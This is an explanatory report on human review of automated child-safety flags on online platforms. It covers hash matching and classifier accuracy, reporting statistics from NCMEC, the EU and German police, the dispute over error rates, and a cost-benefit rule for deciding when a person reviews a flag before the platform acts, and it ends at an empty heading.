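# Human review of automated child-safety decisions on online platforms

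## What is flagged, by whom, and what can follow

Online platforms such as social networks, photo storage services and messaging services run software that searches what their users upload, write and do for signs of child sexual exploitation. Most of what companies report is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. They also report grooming, in which an adult builds up contact with a child in order to abuse them, and sextortion, in which someone uses a sexual image to force the person it shows to provide money or more images. A flag is the software's marking of an item, conversation or account that may involve child exploitation. Human review is a person's check of that flag. A platform can have a person review the flag before acting on it, afterwards, or not at all.

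Many of the largest platforms are American, so US law shapes practice well beyond the United States. It requires companies to report suspected child exploitation once they become aware of it, but it does not require them to look for it, as Coffren (2025) of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) told the US Senate. Each company therefore chooses its own detection tools and largely decides who checks their output.

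### The path of one image

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a cloud storage account. The service's software computes a hash, a short string used to recognise the same file again, and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM. If the hash matches or is close enough to an entry, the software flags the photograph. If not, a trained model may score how likely the photograph is to show abuse, and a high score also raises a flag.

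What happens after a flag depends on the company and the kind of flag. Google has specialist reviewers confirm previously unseen material that its models flag. Amazon has reviewers verify even hash matches on its photo service. Some platforms report hash matches automatically, without anyone looking at them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), which summarises a study based on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, says these companies either have too few reviewers or want to spare staff from seeing the material. In review before action, a reviewer opens the file before the platform closes the account, whereas in review after action the account is closed first, and a wrongly flagged user loses access at least until a reviewer checks the file.

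Once the platform accepts the flag, it removes the photograph, may close the account, and files a report with the CyberTipline, the system for reporting child exploitation run by NCMEC, a US non-profit. A good report includes the image, identifies the user, and gives the time of the upload and the IP address it came from. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to police there. Its analysts also label images by type of content and the child's estimated age range, which helps police decide what to open first. The police may then investigate, which can lead to a search of the user's home.

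At any stage, someone can escalate the case by passing it to a person with more authority or expertise, inside or outside the company. For example, a reviewer who reads in a chat that an adult is due to meet a child that evening would hand the case straight to a senior investigator, who can alert the police directly.

### Three sources of flags

Matching compares new uploads with files already identified as CSAM. An exact match means that the two files are byte for byte the same, as when a user saves a picture under a new name. A near match means that the two images' perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar images, are within a set distance of each other. A picture will therefore still match a lower-resolution copy, even though the files differ. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, found that nearly all the large US platforms he surveyed scan uploads in this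 way. A match flag relies on earlier human work. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies.

Matching cannot find a photograph that nobody has catalogued, so platforms look for new material with a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely material or behaviour is to be abusive. The operator sets a threshold, the score (or, in near matching, the distance) at which the system raises a flag. With a threshold of 0.9, a picture scored 0.93 gets a flag and a picture scored 0.85 does not. A lower score threshold catches more abuse but also wrongly flags more family photographs.

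The remaining source of flags is conversation and conduct. Software can score the text of a chat for signs of grooming, or combine many small facts about an account, none of which means much alone. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) described a system that weighs dozens of combinations of such signals, including whether a teenager has blocked or reported the adult. These flags concern a person's behaviour over time, so there may be no single file a reviewer could open to settle them.

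The same few measures, which are easy to mix up, describe the accuracy of all these systems. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million images, of which 100 show abuse. Its software flags 180 images, of which 90 are abusive and 90 are harmless.

- Recall is the share of truly abusive items that the system flags. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 out of 180, or 50%. One minus precision is the share of flags that are wrong, in this case also 50%.
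- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags: 90 out of 999,900, or about 0.009%.

The vendor of this software could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate below one in ten thousand even if half the flags in the reviewers' queue were mistakes. A classifier's score can also mislead, because people tend to read 0.9 as "90% likely". That reading is safe only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency, so about 900 of every 1,000 images scored 0.9 show abuse. An uncalibrated score only ranks images against each other.

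### From a hidden post to a police search

The mildest consequences include hiding a post or no longer recommending an account to others. Meta also limits how adults whose behaviour looks suspicious can find, follow or interact with teenagers. In 2025 it singled out over 265 million accounts on Facebook and over 135 million on Instagram for this kind of treatment, far too many for people to check each one.

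Teenage settings are a little more intrusive. On Meta's services, they make an account private and allow messages only from people the user follows or is already connected to. An adult given these settings by mistake would find the account awkward to use until someone corrected the error.

The platform then removes the image, and after that suspends or closes the account. When Meta disables an account for a severe child-safety violation, it also tries to disable other accounts it believes belong to the same person, and it restricts the person's devices from opening new ones. Grimm points out that many people depend on a handful of accounts for many services, so a false accusation can cut someone off from far more than the service where the image appeared.

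A CyberTipline report is even more serious, because it identifies a person to the police as a possible offender against children, and an apology from the platform does not undo that. If a company thinks someone is in immediate danger, it may also alert emergency services, who can send an officer to the home the same day. A report can ultimately lead to a home search, an arrest and a prosecution, and to the rescue of a child.

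Even when a flag correctly identifies an image, it doesn't settle which of these steps the user deserves. According to Grimm, in 2021 Meta examined 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC and judged that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. These users had passed on an image in outrage or as a tasteless joke, or were teenagers who had consensually shared pictures with each other. The sample is small and the judgement is Meta's own, but the policy the company described in October 2026 makes the same distinction. Under that policy, Meta removes violating content in every case and disables the account where the signals point to malicious sharing.

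### Confidence and impact

What a platform should do with a flag depends on confidence and impact, which are largely unrelated. Confidence is how likely the flag is to be correct. Impact is what happens if the platform acts on an incorrect flag or fails to act on a correct one.

The harm done by a wrong estimate of a user's age depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose that software wrongly concludes that a woman of 22 is 16. If the only result is that she gets teenage settings, the harm is slight. If the estimate goes into a report about a man she has been exchanging sexual messages with, a lawful conversation between adults becomes suspected exploitation of a child, even though the software's confidence in the estimate is the same. Meta does report cases in which its age classifier contradicts the age a user has given, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing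 Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) lists false positives from that classifier among NCMEC's complaints about the company. Meta replied that it had since added more of the conversation to such reports, along with a label for those in which only the classifier indicates a minor.

Amazon's detections in AI training data warranted very low confidence but put hardly any users at risk. In 2025, it scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and sent 1,098,047 automated reports to NCMEC. After people reviewed the material, Amazon concluded that 99.60% of the reports were false positives and retracted all but the 4,376 that were CSAM. The reports carried no information about a suspect, so the mistakes did not send police to anyone's home. The same error rate in reports that named the holders of private accounts would have seriously harmed many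 people. NCMEC and law enforcement still received more than a million reports that no one could act on. Amazon now has people confirm such detections before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

Dropping a flag can also do harm, and that harm is much harder to judge in advance. Google describes a report about a single, already known image. The police who followed it up found that the account holder was abusing children in his or her care, and three children were rescued. The image itself may have given no indication of this. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that, in police work generally, two reports may each document one person uploading one file, yet one may lead nowhere and the other may uncover continuing abuse, with nothing in either to show which is which. A reviewer can often become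 fairly sure what a picture shows but can seldom know whether the account holder is abusing children, so a platform cannot assume that a minor-looking flag is safe to drop.

### The scale of reporting in 2025

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies submitted all but about 170,000 of them. Their reports contained 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million other files. Fewer than half of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

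Five companies sent more than 75% of all reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did so that year. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports, about half the total, and TikTok sent over 3.6 million. A software change at one large company can therefore shift the worldwide total, and a wrong setting at one company can send the police more cases than hundreds of other companies combined. Of all reports, 77% concerned people outside the United States and 9% concerned people inside it. NCMEC could not determine the location for the remaining 14%.

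The total is a poor measure of how much abuse there is. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its counts show the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are. One report also does not always mean one incident. In 2024 NCMEC began to let large platforms bundle the many reports that a single viral image generates, and NCMEC's Yiota Souras told Congress that it had expected a marked drop once Meta, the only company to use the feature, adopted it. The total did fall, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. The 2025 total of 21.3 million includes reports that Amazon retracted, which make up about one in twenty.

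In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to law enforcement, roughly one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC sorts the reports it passes on into two categories. A referral is a report in which the company has given police enough information to work with, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. An informational report has too little information, or contains viral imagery that has already reached NCMEC many times. For example, a report with a photograph, an account name and an internet address that points to Leeds would normally be a referral, but it would be informational if nothing in it showed who uploaded the photograph. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. Those add up to 23.3 million, two million more than the 21.3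 million reports it received. NCMEC does not explain the difference, so neither count can be treated as a share of the reports received.

The labels "referral" and "informational" describe how useful a report is to police, not whether the flag was correct. A genuine image of abuse is informational if it has no location attached, and a harmless picture can become a referral if it arrives with a full name and address. Reports can also be sorted wrongly. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a new report type for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was to handle as informational. By Meta's account, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports straight to the US police task forces for internet crimes against children. Meta says that it discovered the error in January 2026 and that fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching those task forces by about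 45%.

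## Estimating how many flags are wrong

Even software with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can raise a hundred wrong flags for every right one, because abuse images are so rare among the pictures people upload. To estimate precision (the share of flags that are right), a platform needs the software's recall, its false-positive rate, and the prevalence of abuse (the share of scanned items that are abusive).

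### Working out precision

Call the prevalence p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. The abusive items that the software flags make up a fraction p × r of everything it scans. The harmless items that it flags make up a fraction (1 − p) × f. Precision is the abusive part of the flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a service scans 100 million images and 1 in 100,000 shows abuse, so 1,000 are abusive and 99,999,000 are harmless. With a recall of 90%, the software flags 900 of the abusive images and misses 100. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 99,999 harmless images. Only 900 of the 100,899 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, even though the software handles 99.9% of harmless images correctly. Amazon's automated reports of 2025 had an even lower precision of 0.40%, since 99.60% of them were wrong.

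If the false-positive rate falls to one in a million, the software flags only about 100 harmless images, and precision rises to about 90%. Improving recall instead would barely improve precision. At the original false-positive rate, software that caught all 1,000 abusive images would still have a precision of only 1%. Wrong flags outnumber right ones when the false-positive rate is higher than roughly prevalence times recall, which is nine in a million in this example.

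Detection counts give only a rough idea of prevalence on a real service, because nobody knows how much abuse the software missed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects data from companies that scan messaging and email services. Microsoft told the Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 1 in 370,000. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images from the EU in 2023 and found two. If these rates are close to the true prevalence, software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in a million would have a precision of about 71% at Microsoft and 7% at LinkedIn. A supplier's precision figure from one service is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

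A platform can also raise precision by scanning less. Suppose it runs the software with the 0.1% false-positive rate only on accounts that other users have reported, and that 1 in 100 images on those accounts shows abuse. Precision then rises from 0.9% to about 90%, but the software misses any abuse on accounts that nobody has reported.

Official documents can mix up these measures too. The Commission's report cites Thorn, a US non-profit that makes detection software, for the claim that a classifier can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". At 90% recall, both figures can be correct only if about one in ten scanned images is abusive. On the service with 1 abusive image in 100,000, 99% precision at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about one in 11 million.

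The term "accuracy" is similarly ambiguous. The Commission cites an accuracy of 87% for grooming detection at Yubo, a social app, and then 92% for machine-learning methods in published research. Yubo's figure is precision, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. The research figure is the share of all conversations, including harmless ones, that the software classified correctly. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involved grooming, software that never flagged anything would score 99.999% on that measure.

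### Why a score of 0.99 need not mean 99%

Many classifiers produce scores that nobody has calibrated, and these can be too high throughout even if they rank images well.

A classifier's scores can also be well calibrated in the laboratory but badly calibrated in use, because developers test on collections that contain far more abuse than real traffic. Suppose half of the test images are abusive, and so are 99% of the images scored 0.99. The score has then raised the odds that an image is abusive from even to 99 to 1, multiplying them by 99. On a service where 1 image in 100,000 is abusive, the odds begin at 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 99 gives roughly 1 to 1,010, so an image scored 0.99 has about a 0.1% chance of being abusive. This calculation assumes that abusive images look much the same on the service as in the test set, and that harmless images do too. If more of the service's harmless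 images resemble abuse, as family photographs of small children in the bath might, the chance is even lower.

New kinds of content add to the problem. The Commission cites NCMEC figures in which reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. A classifier trained before then had few such images to learn from, so its scores for them could be too high or too low.

The mix of content changes over time, even when the types of content are familiar. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect better detection or new reporting habits rather than more grooming, but a platform that calibrated its grooming classifier in 2022 would have had little reason to trust the same scores two years later.

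### Checking the scores on live traffic

A service can find out what a score means on its platform by having trained reviewers label a random sample of recent items at each score level, then comparing the share that is abusive with the score. The reviewers should not see the score, since someone who sees a score of 99% may be reluctant to disagree. The sample has to come from everything the software scanned, because items that users appealed about or that moderators found interesting are not typical.

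Here is an invented example for one week on one service, with 200 images sampled from each band.

| Score | Images that week | Average score | Abusive in sample of 200 | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 8,000 | 0.65 | 6 | 3% |
| 0.80–0.95 | 3,000 | 0.88 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 800 | 0.97 | 110 | 55% |
| above 0.99 | 400 | 0.995 | 164 | 82% |

If the scores were calibrated, the share of abusive images in each band would be close to the band's average score, but it is well below that in every band. The gap is too large to be due to chance. In the top band, 164 of the 200 sampled images were abusive, so the true share is very probably between 76% and 87%, while calibrated scores would put it above 99%. The platform can now treat a score above 0.99 as about an 82% chance that the image is abusive, at least until the software or the traffic changes and it has to sample again.

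To get the overall precision, the platform must weight each band by its size. With a threshold of 0.95, the top two bands contain about 440 and 328 abusive images, so about 768 of the 1,200 flags are right, or 64%. Pooling the two samples would give 69%, because the smaller, more accurate band supplied half the sampled images.

Recall is much harder to measure. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky using two samples of its live traffic. They labelled 1,000 posts that the service had marked as harmful and agreed with the mark on 83.7% of them, which is the service's precision. They then labelled 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, a recall of 22.2%. The audit covered harmful posts in general, not child safety, and the researchers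 did the labelling themselves.

A platform can use this method to estimate precision for CSAM, but not recall. If 1 image in 100,000 is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include no abuse, and reviewers would have to look at a million images to find about ten abusive ones. Sampling heavily just below the flagging threshold makes more sense, because most of the near misses should be there. The platform can also check how the classifier scored images that later appeared on lists of known CSAM, although this measures recall only for abuse that somebody eventually found.

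### Moving the threshold

The service can use the same sample to estimate the effects of other thresholds. At its current threshold of 0.95, it makes 768 correct flags and 432 wrong ones a week. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch about 600 more abusive images and add 2,400 wrong flags, or four for each extra image. Lowering it further, from 0.80 to 0.50, would catch another 240 and add 7,760 wrong flags, or about 32 for each extra image. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut wrong flags to 72 but miss 440 abusive images that the service now catches.

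At a threshold of 0.50, 13% of all flags are right, but in the lowest score band only 3% are. When deciding whether to lower a threshold, the platform should look at the precision of the flags it would add, not the average for all flags.

The European Commission describes the same trade-off for images and for grooming. It notes that a company may accept more wrong flags to miss less abuse, and rely on people to filter out the mistakes. This takes more review time. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each image, the 12,200 flags at a threshold of 0.50 would take about 100 hours a week, compared with 10 hours for the 1,200 flags at 0.95.

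### What companies told the European Commission

EU privacy law bars companies from monitoring private messages without users' consent. Since 2021, a temporary exception has let messaging and email providers voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse, provided they report their error rates, among other things, each year. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, as The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reported. The EU has since reinstated it until 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

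Five companies reported for 2023 and 2024. None separated its technologies, and they calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash-match flags that reviewers did not confirm, out of all such flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for grooming or new CSAM on which moderators took no action |
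| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items Meta acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account restrictions reversed, out of appeals |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, by its own account; it reversed decisions on 34 items |

Only Google and Yubo measured the share of flags that were wrong. Google's error rate was low, but its figures cover about 3,400 matches to known material, where errors should be rarest. The rate appeared to halve between 2023 and 2024, but the difference was eight images and could well be chance. Yubo's figures cover the harder task of finding new material and grooming, and about one in eight of its flags was wrong in 2024. The gap between the two companies probably reflects what they were looking for more than the quality of their software.

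Meta's percentage is lower than either, but it counts only decisions that users appealed and Meta then reversed. In 2023 users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million decisions, and Meta reversed 4.6% of those. If the other decisions had been wrong equally often, the error rate would have been 4.6% rather than 0.32%. Users with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true rate may well lie between the two, but appeals alone are not enough to calculate it. LinkedIn's figure is zero because it had no appeals to count, so it doesn't measure how often LinkedIn's decisions were wrong.

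The Commission concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm the material that software flags as possible CSAM. This fits Google's data and, less closely, Yubo's. The other three companies supplied nothing that could confirm or contradict it.

The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used tool for near matching, produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. This doesn't conflict with Google's 0.54%, because the two numbers have different denominators. Google divided by flags, while the PhotoDNA estimate concerns how rarely the tool mistakes one image for another. The PhotoDNA estimate also excludes cases where the tool correctly matches an image that should never have been on the list.

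### How many reports the police found relevant

Police figures cover reports that have already passed through the software, any company review and NCMEC. Germany publishes the clearest ones. Its Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) receives NCMEC's reports about users in the country and checks whether each one concerns a crime under German law before passing it to the responsible regional police. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports, of which 106,353, or 52%, were criminally relevant, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. A Bundestag (2025) paper records 89,336 relevant reports in 2023, just under half of the 180,287 that Germany received.

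The BKA's July 2026 press release, *Keine Entwarnung*, gives over 100,000 relevant reports for 2025 but no total. According to Security.NL's *Duitse politie* (2026), the BKA's new report found that most of that year's reports were irrelevant. Security.NL also cites a claim by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes message scanning, that 113,000 private photographs, videos and chats had wrongly reached the German authorities. If he was counting irrelevant reports, between 47% and 50% of the 2025 total was relevant.

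"Not relevant" here means that the BKA saw no crime under German law. That can happen for reasons that reflect very differently on the software:

- The flag was right, but the conduct is lawful in Germany. Kerstin Claus, the federal commissioner, says that grooming of 14- to 17-year-olds is not yet a crime there. If software correctly identifies a man of 40 grooming a girl of 15, and nothing else in the chat is illegal, the report may still be irrelevant.
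- The flag was right, but the report contains too little for the police to establish a crime, for example because the company left out the file.
- The flag was wrong, and the image or conversation was harmless.

The totals do not show how many reports belong in each group. The sharp rise in grooming reports since 2022 could have increased the number of correct but irrelevant reports even if the software made no more mistakes than before.

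"Relevant" also does not mean that the police found an adult offender. In 2025, minors made up about half of the suspects both in German cases involving sexual images of children and in those involving sexual images of adolescents. The BKA says many of these minors had filmed themselves or forwarded images without thinking.

Other European countries count different things again, which makes their figures hard to set beside Germany's.

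| Country and year | Reports | Smaller count | Meaning of the smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 (52%) | Criminally relevant under German law |
| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 (19%) | Cases that the police opened |
| Belgium, 2024 | 26,752 | 4,284 (16%) | Reports the police could act on |
| Ireland, 2024 | 13,334 | none given | – |

Denmark's 19% does not mean that 81% of the flags were wrong. Police may not pursue a genuine report because they lack a suspect or staff, and one case may cover several reports about the same person. Sweden told the Commission that it merges such reports, and that some reports it receives describe nothing illegal under Swedish law. Belgium's percentage is rougher because it divides Belgium's own count, which covers only reports from social media companies, by NCMEC's total. Ireland gave the Commission a total but not the share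 that was relevant, and the Commission's data does not include Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

### The dispute over the German figures

Critics of scanning treat the irrelevant half of the German reports as false alarms. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* gives an "actual error rate" of 50–75%, a figure he attributes to the German police and the former EU commissioner Ylva Johansson. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the BKA still receives more than 500 reports a day and that only slightly more than half are relevant. A heading in the article calls the other half false reports. The article quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of the German parliament, who says these false reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular.

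The evidence does not fully support this as a claim about the software. A report can be irrelevant in Germany even if the flag behind it was correct, so the German figures for 2024 are consistent with any share of wrong flags up to 48%. Breyer also misreads the Commission's error rates. He concludes that the software must be even less accurate than the rates suggest because they leave out human review. The Commission explains that the rates describe the software's output before anyone has reviewed it. If so, the reports that companies send after a review should contain fewer mistakes than the rates suggest, although Meta's figure, which comes from appeals, fits neither account well.

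His estimate for Yubo is better supported. If all the cases Yubo counted in those categories began as automated flags, its error rates imply about 1,900 wrong flags in the EU in 2023 and 670 in 2024. Moderators rejected these flags, so they should not have led to police reports, but someone at the company still read those users' private messages.

The organisations that defend scanning mostly talk about what it finds, not how often it is wrong. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, warns that fewer reports would mean fewer chances to stop offenders. According to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, made a similar case before the EU exception lapsed, noting that her agency had processed 1.1 million CyberTipline reports for 24 countries in 2025. NCMEC's *Voluntary Detection by Online Platforms*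 states that reports concerning the EU fell by 58% within 18 weeks when EU law restricted scanning in December 2020. It acknowledges that opponents dispute the technology's accuracy and point to false accusations, but does not address the police relevance figures.

The drop in 2020 is good evidence that many reports depend on scanning, but not that those reports were correct. The drop after the lapse in April 2026 was much smaller in Germany, where the BKA received only slightly fewer reports and could find no definite link to the change in the law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds.

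The critics' privacy argument is stronger than their argument about error rates because it applies regardless of why a report was irrelevant. A teenager whose lawful picture ends up with the police loses the same privacy whether the software misclassified the picture or German law permits it. The remedies differ, however. Better software or more careful review would help with misclassified pictures, but reports about lawful conduct would continue until companies or NCMEC took German law into account before forwarding them.

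The BKA could largely settle the factual question itself, since its staff already check every report. If they took a random sample of 400 irrelevant reports and recorded whether each was lawful, unusable or wrongly flagged, they would know each group's share to within about five percentage points.

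## Deciding which actions wait for a person

Reviewing a flag before acting on it makes sense when the review is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. It prevents harm when the reviewer catches a wrong flag. It causes harm because it takes staff time, exposes reviewers to abuse material, holds up action on flags that are right, and sometimes ends with a reviewer clearing real abuse by mistake. A platform can weigh these effects with a simple rule, which is to review first when

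q·r·H > c + (1 − q)(D + m·M)

The left side is the average harm that review prevents per flag, and the right side is what review costs.

- q is the chance that the flag is wrong, or one minus precision for flags of the same kind and score.
- r is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong flag.
- H is the harm of acting on a wrong flag, such as an innocent user losing their account.
- c is the cost of one review, including the effect on the reviewer of seeing the material.
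- D is the harm done while a true flag waits for review.
- m is the chance that a reviewer clears a true flag.
- M is the harm that follows from clearing it, such as abuse that continues because nobody acted.

A platform can estimate q by sampling live traffic, and r and m by giving reviewers items whose correct answer it already knows.

The rule above comes from comparing two totals. If the platform acts on every flag without review, the expected harm per flag is q·H. If it reviews first, each review adds c, acting on wrong flags that reviewers miss adds q(1 − r)H, and delay and mistaken clearances on true flags add (1 − q)(D + m·M). Reviewing first is better when its total is lower, and cancelling the terms common to both totals gives the rule.

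### Three flags compared

The numbers below are illustrative. All harms and costs are in the same arbitrary units, with r = 0.9, H = 1,000, c = 2, m = 0.03 and M = 200.

| Flag | q | D | Harm prevented | Cost of reviewing first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image found by a classifier | 2% | 1 | 18 | 8.9 | Review first |
| Match to a known image | 0.01% | 1 | 0.09 | 9.0 | Act, then check a sample |
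| Chat in which an adult seems to be arranging to meet a child | 2% | 100 | 18 | 105.9 | Protect at once, review in parallel |

For the new image, the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18, and the right side is 2 + 0.98 × (1 + 0.03 × 200), or about 8.9. Nearly 6 of those 8.9 units come from reviewers wrongly clearing real abuse, so the platform would gain more from reducing those errors than from making reviews faster or cheaper.

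With these values, the platform should review first when q is above about 1%. Even if reviews cost nothing, they would not be worthwhile below about 0.8%, because the delay and mistaken clearances would do more harm than catching the few wrong flags would prevent. Real classifiers can have error rates well above 1%. At Yubo's 2024 error rate of 13%, review would prevent 117 units of harm at a cost of about 8.

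The chat is as likely to be a false alarm as the new image, but an hour's delay could let the meeting happen. The platform should therefore immediately block the adult from contacting the child, keep a copy of the conversation, and have a reviewer read it while the block is in place.

### What the answer depends on

H and M can't be measured the way q can. Setting H at 1,000 and M at 200 means treating one wrongful account closure as equal in harm to five true flags cleared by mistake. Someone could reasonably give more weight to missed abuse. If M is above about 510, the result changes, and the platform should act on the new image without waiting for review.

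Better reviewing can sometimes settle such a disagreement. Suppose M and H are both 1,000. If reviewers clear 3% of true flags, reviewing first causes 32 units of harm and prevents 18. If a second reviewer has to agree before a flag is cleared, and this cuts m to 1%, the harm caused falls to about 13 units and reviewing first is better again. This calculation leaves out the extra staff time, which would be small if reviewers clear few flags.

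Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how long the queue is. If the harm of delay grows by one unit an hour, reviewing the new image before acting stops being worthwhile when the wait exceeds about ten hours. A platform that sets its policy when the queue takes an hour should have another plan for weeks when it takes two days, such as hiding flagged images until someone can look at them.

### Different actions on the same flag

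A platform can decide separately about a flagged image and the person who uploaded it, blocking the image immediately but waiting for a reviewer before taking any action against the uploader. The table applies the rule to three possible actions on the new image, with q still at 2%. The values of H, D and M are again illustrative.

| Action | H | D | M | Harm prevented | Cost of reviewing first | Decision |
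|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the image | 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.18 | 27.5 | Act now |
| Close the account | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 18 | 8.9 | Review first |
| Name the user to the police | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 90 | 36.3 | Review first |

Blocking a harmless holiday photograph for a few hours does little damage, while leaving a real abuse image up lets other people see and copy it. Once the platform has blocked the image, waiting to close the account does less harm, so D is only 1 in that row. The same review can also serve both the account decision and the police report, so the platform pays for only one.

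The chance of being wrong can differ between actions too. A match to a known image may almost certainly be right about the image but still be a poor guide to the user's intentions, as Meta found when it examined accounts it had reported. If a platform's policy is to close only the accounts of malicious sharers, the relevant q is the chance that the user isn't one, which could be far above 0.01%. Review will help only if the reviewer can see the surrounding messages or the account's history, because the image alone won't show why someone sent it.

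How easily an action can be reversed decides whether reviewing in parallel is any use. Let h be the harm of a wrong action that lasts only until a reviewer corrects it. Acting at once and reviewing in parallel is better than reviewing first when

q·r·h < (1 − q)·D

Suppose wrongly blocking the adult in the chat from messaging for an hour has an h of 10. The left side is then 0.18 and the right side is 98, so the block should come before the review. The review is still worth doing if the block would otherwise become a permanent ban with an H of 1,000, because it would prevent about 18 units of harm at a cost of about 8.

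For a police report, h is almost as large as H, because the police will still know about the accusation even if the platform withdraws it, so reviewing in parallel does the user little good. Account closures are in between. They are reversible in principle, but a user who loses their email for three weeks may miss a job offer before anyone restores it. If nobody reviews the closure and the user has no working appeal, h equals H.

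### Errors the software is sure about

Many platforms would naturally send reviewers only the software's low-confidence flags and act automatically on the rest. This uses reviewers' time where they are most likely to change the outcome, but no one then sees the mistakes that the software makes with high confidence.

In the previous section's invented week of sampling, the scores of the 400 images in the top band implied about two mistakes, but the sample implied about 72. If the platform had automatically closed accounts for images scoring above 0.99 and reviewed only lower scores, it would have wrongly closed up to 72 accounts that week, and its records would not have shown the mistakes.

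Confident errors also tend to repeat. If someone mistakenly adds a harmless picture to a hash list, every copy will match perfectly, and none will look doubtful enough to send to a reviewer. A wrong setting can have the same effect on a larger scale. Amazon's retracted reports of 2025 show how many errors can go out before a person checks them.

A platform can fix this by having people check a random sample of the flags that its software handles alone. The sample can be small. If reviewers check 300 random matches and find no mistakes, the platform can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, which is the threshold for closing an account in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks without a mistake, but the platform doesn't need that much precision for this decision. It needs to keep sampling because a new hash list or software update can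 suddenly change the error rate.

### The case against reviewing near-certain matches

Critics of routine review argue that checking matches to known images wastes reviewers' time and harms them for almost no benefit. At a q of 0.01%, reviewers would have to look at about 11,000 matches to prevent one wrong action, and virtually all of those images would show real abuse. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 90 hours of viewing. If reviewers wrongly cleared 3% of the true matches, they would also let through about 330 abusive images for every wrong action they prevented. m may well be lower than 3% for images that experts have already classified, but it would have to be extremely low for the trade-off to favor review.

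Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* notes that platforms can block matches without anyone having to view the material. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* cites an estimate by Google that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known. If a company with a similar mix reviewed only new material, its staff would see about a tenth as much abuse imagery. NCMEC calls human review "at some level" an important consideration but doesn't say how much review is needed.

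The argument depends on the matches being near-certain, which some experts dispute. More than 800 scientists and researchers told the European Parliament that current systems cannot reliably detect even known CSAM across hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). The best available figures on false alarms are less alarming. Google's 2024 error rate for hash matches was 0.54%, which is 54 times the 0.01% in the example but below the tipping points of about 1% for closing an account and 0.8% for a police report.

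So for known images the critics are mostly right. Blocking them without prior review is easy to justify, and under the values used here, a platform with Google's error rate could also justify automatic reports, though only by a narrow margin. If H for a false police report were 10,000 instead of 5,000, that error rate would be high enough to call for review first. Under US law, whether the company has opened a file can also affect whether police may open it without a warrant.

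### The UK codes

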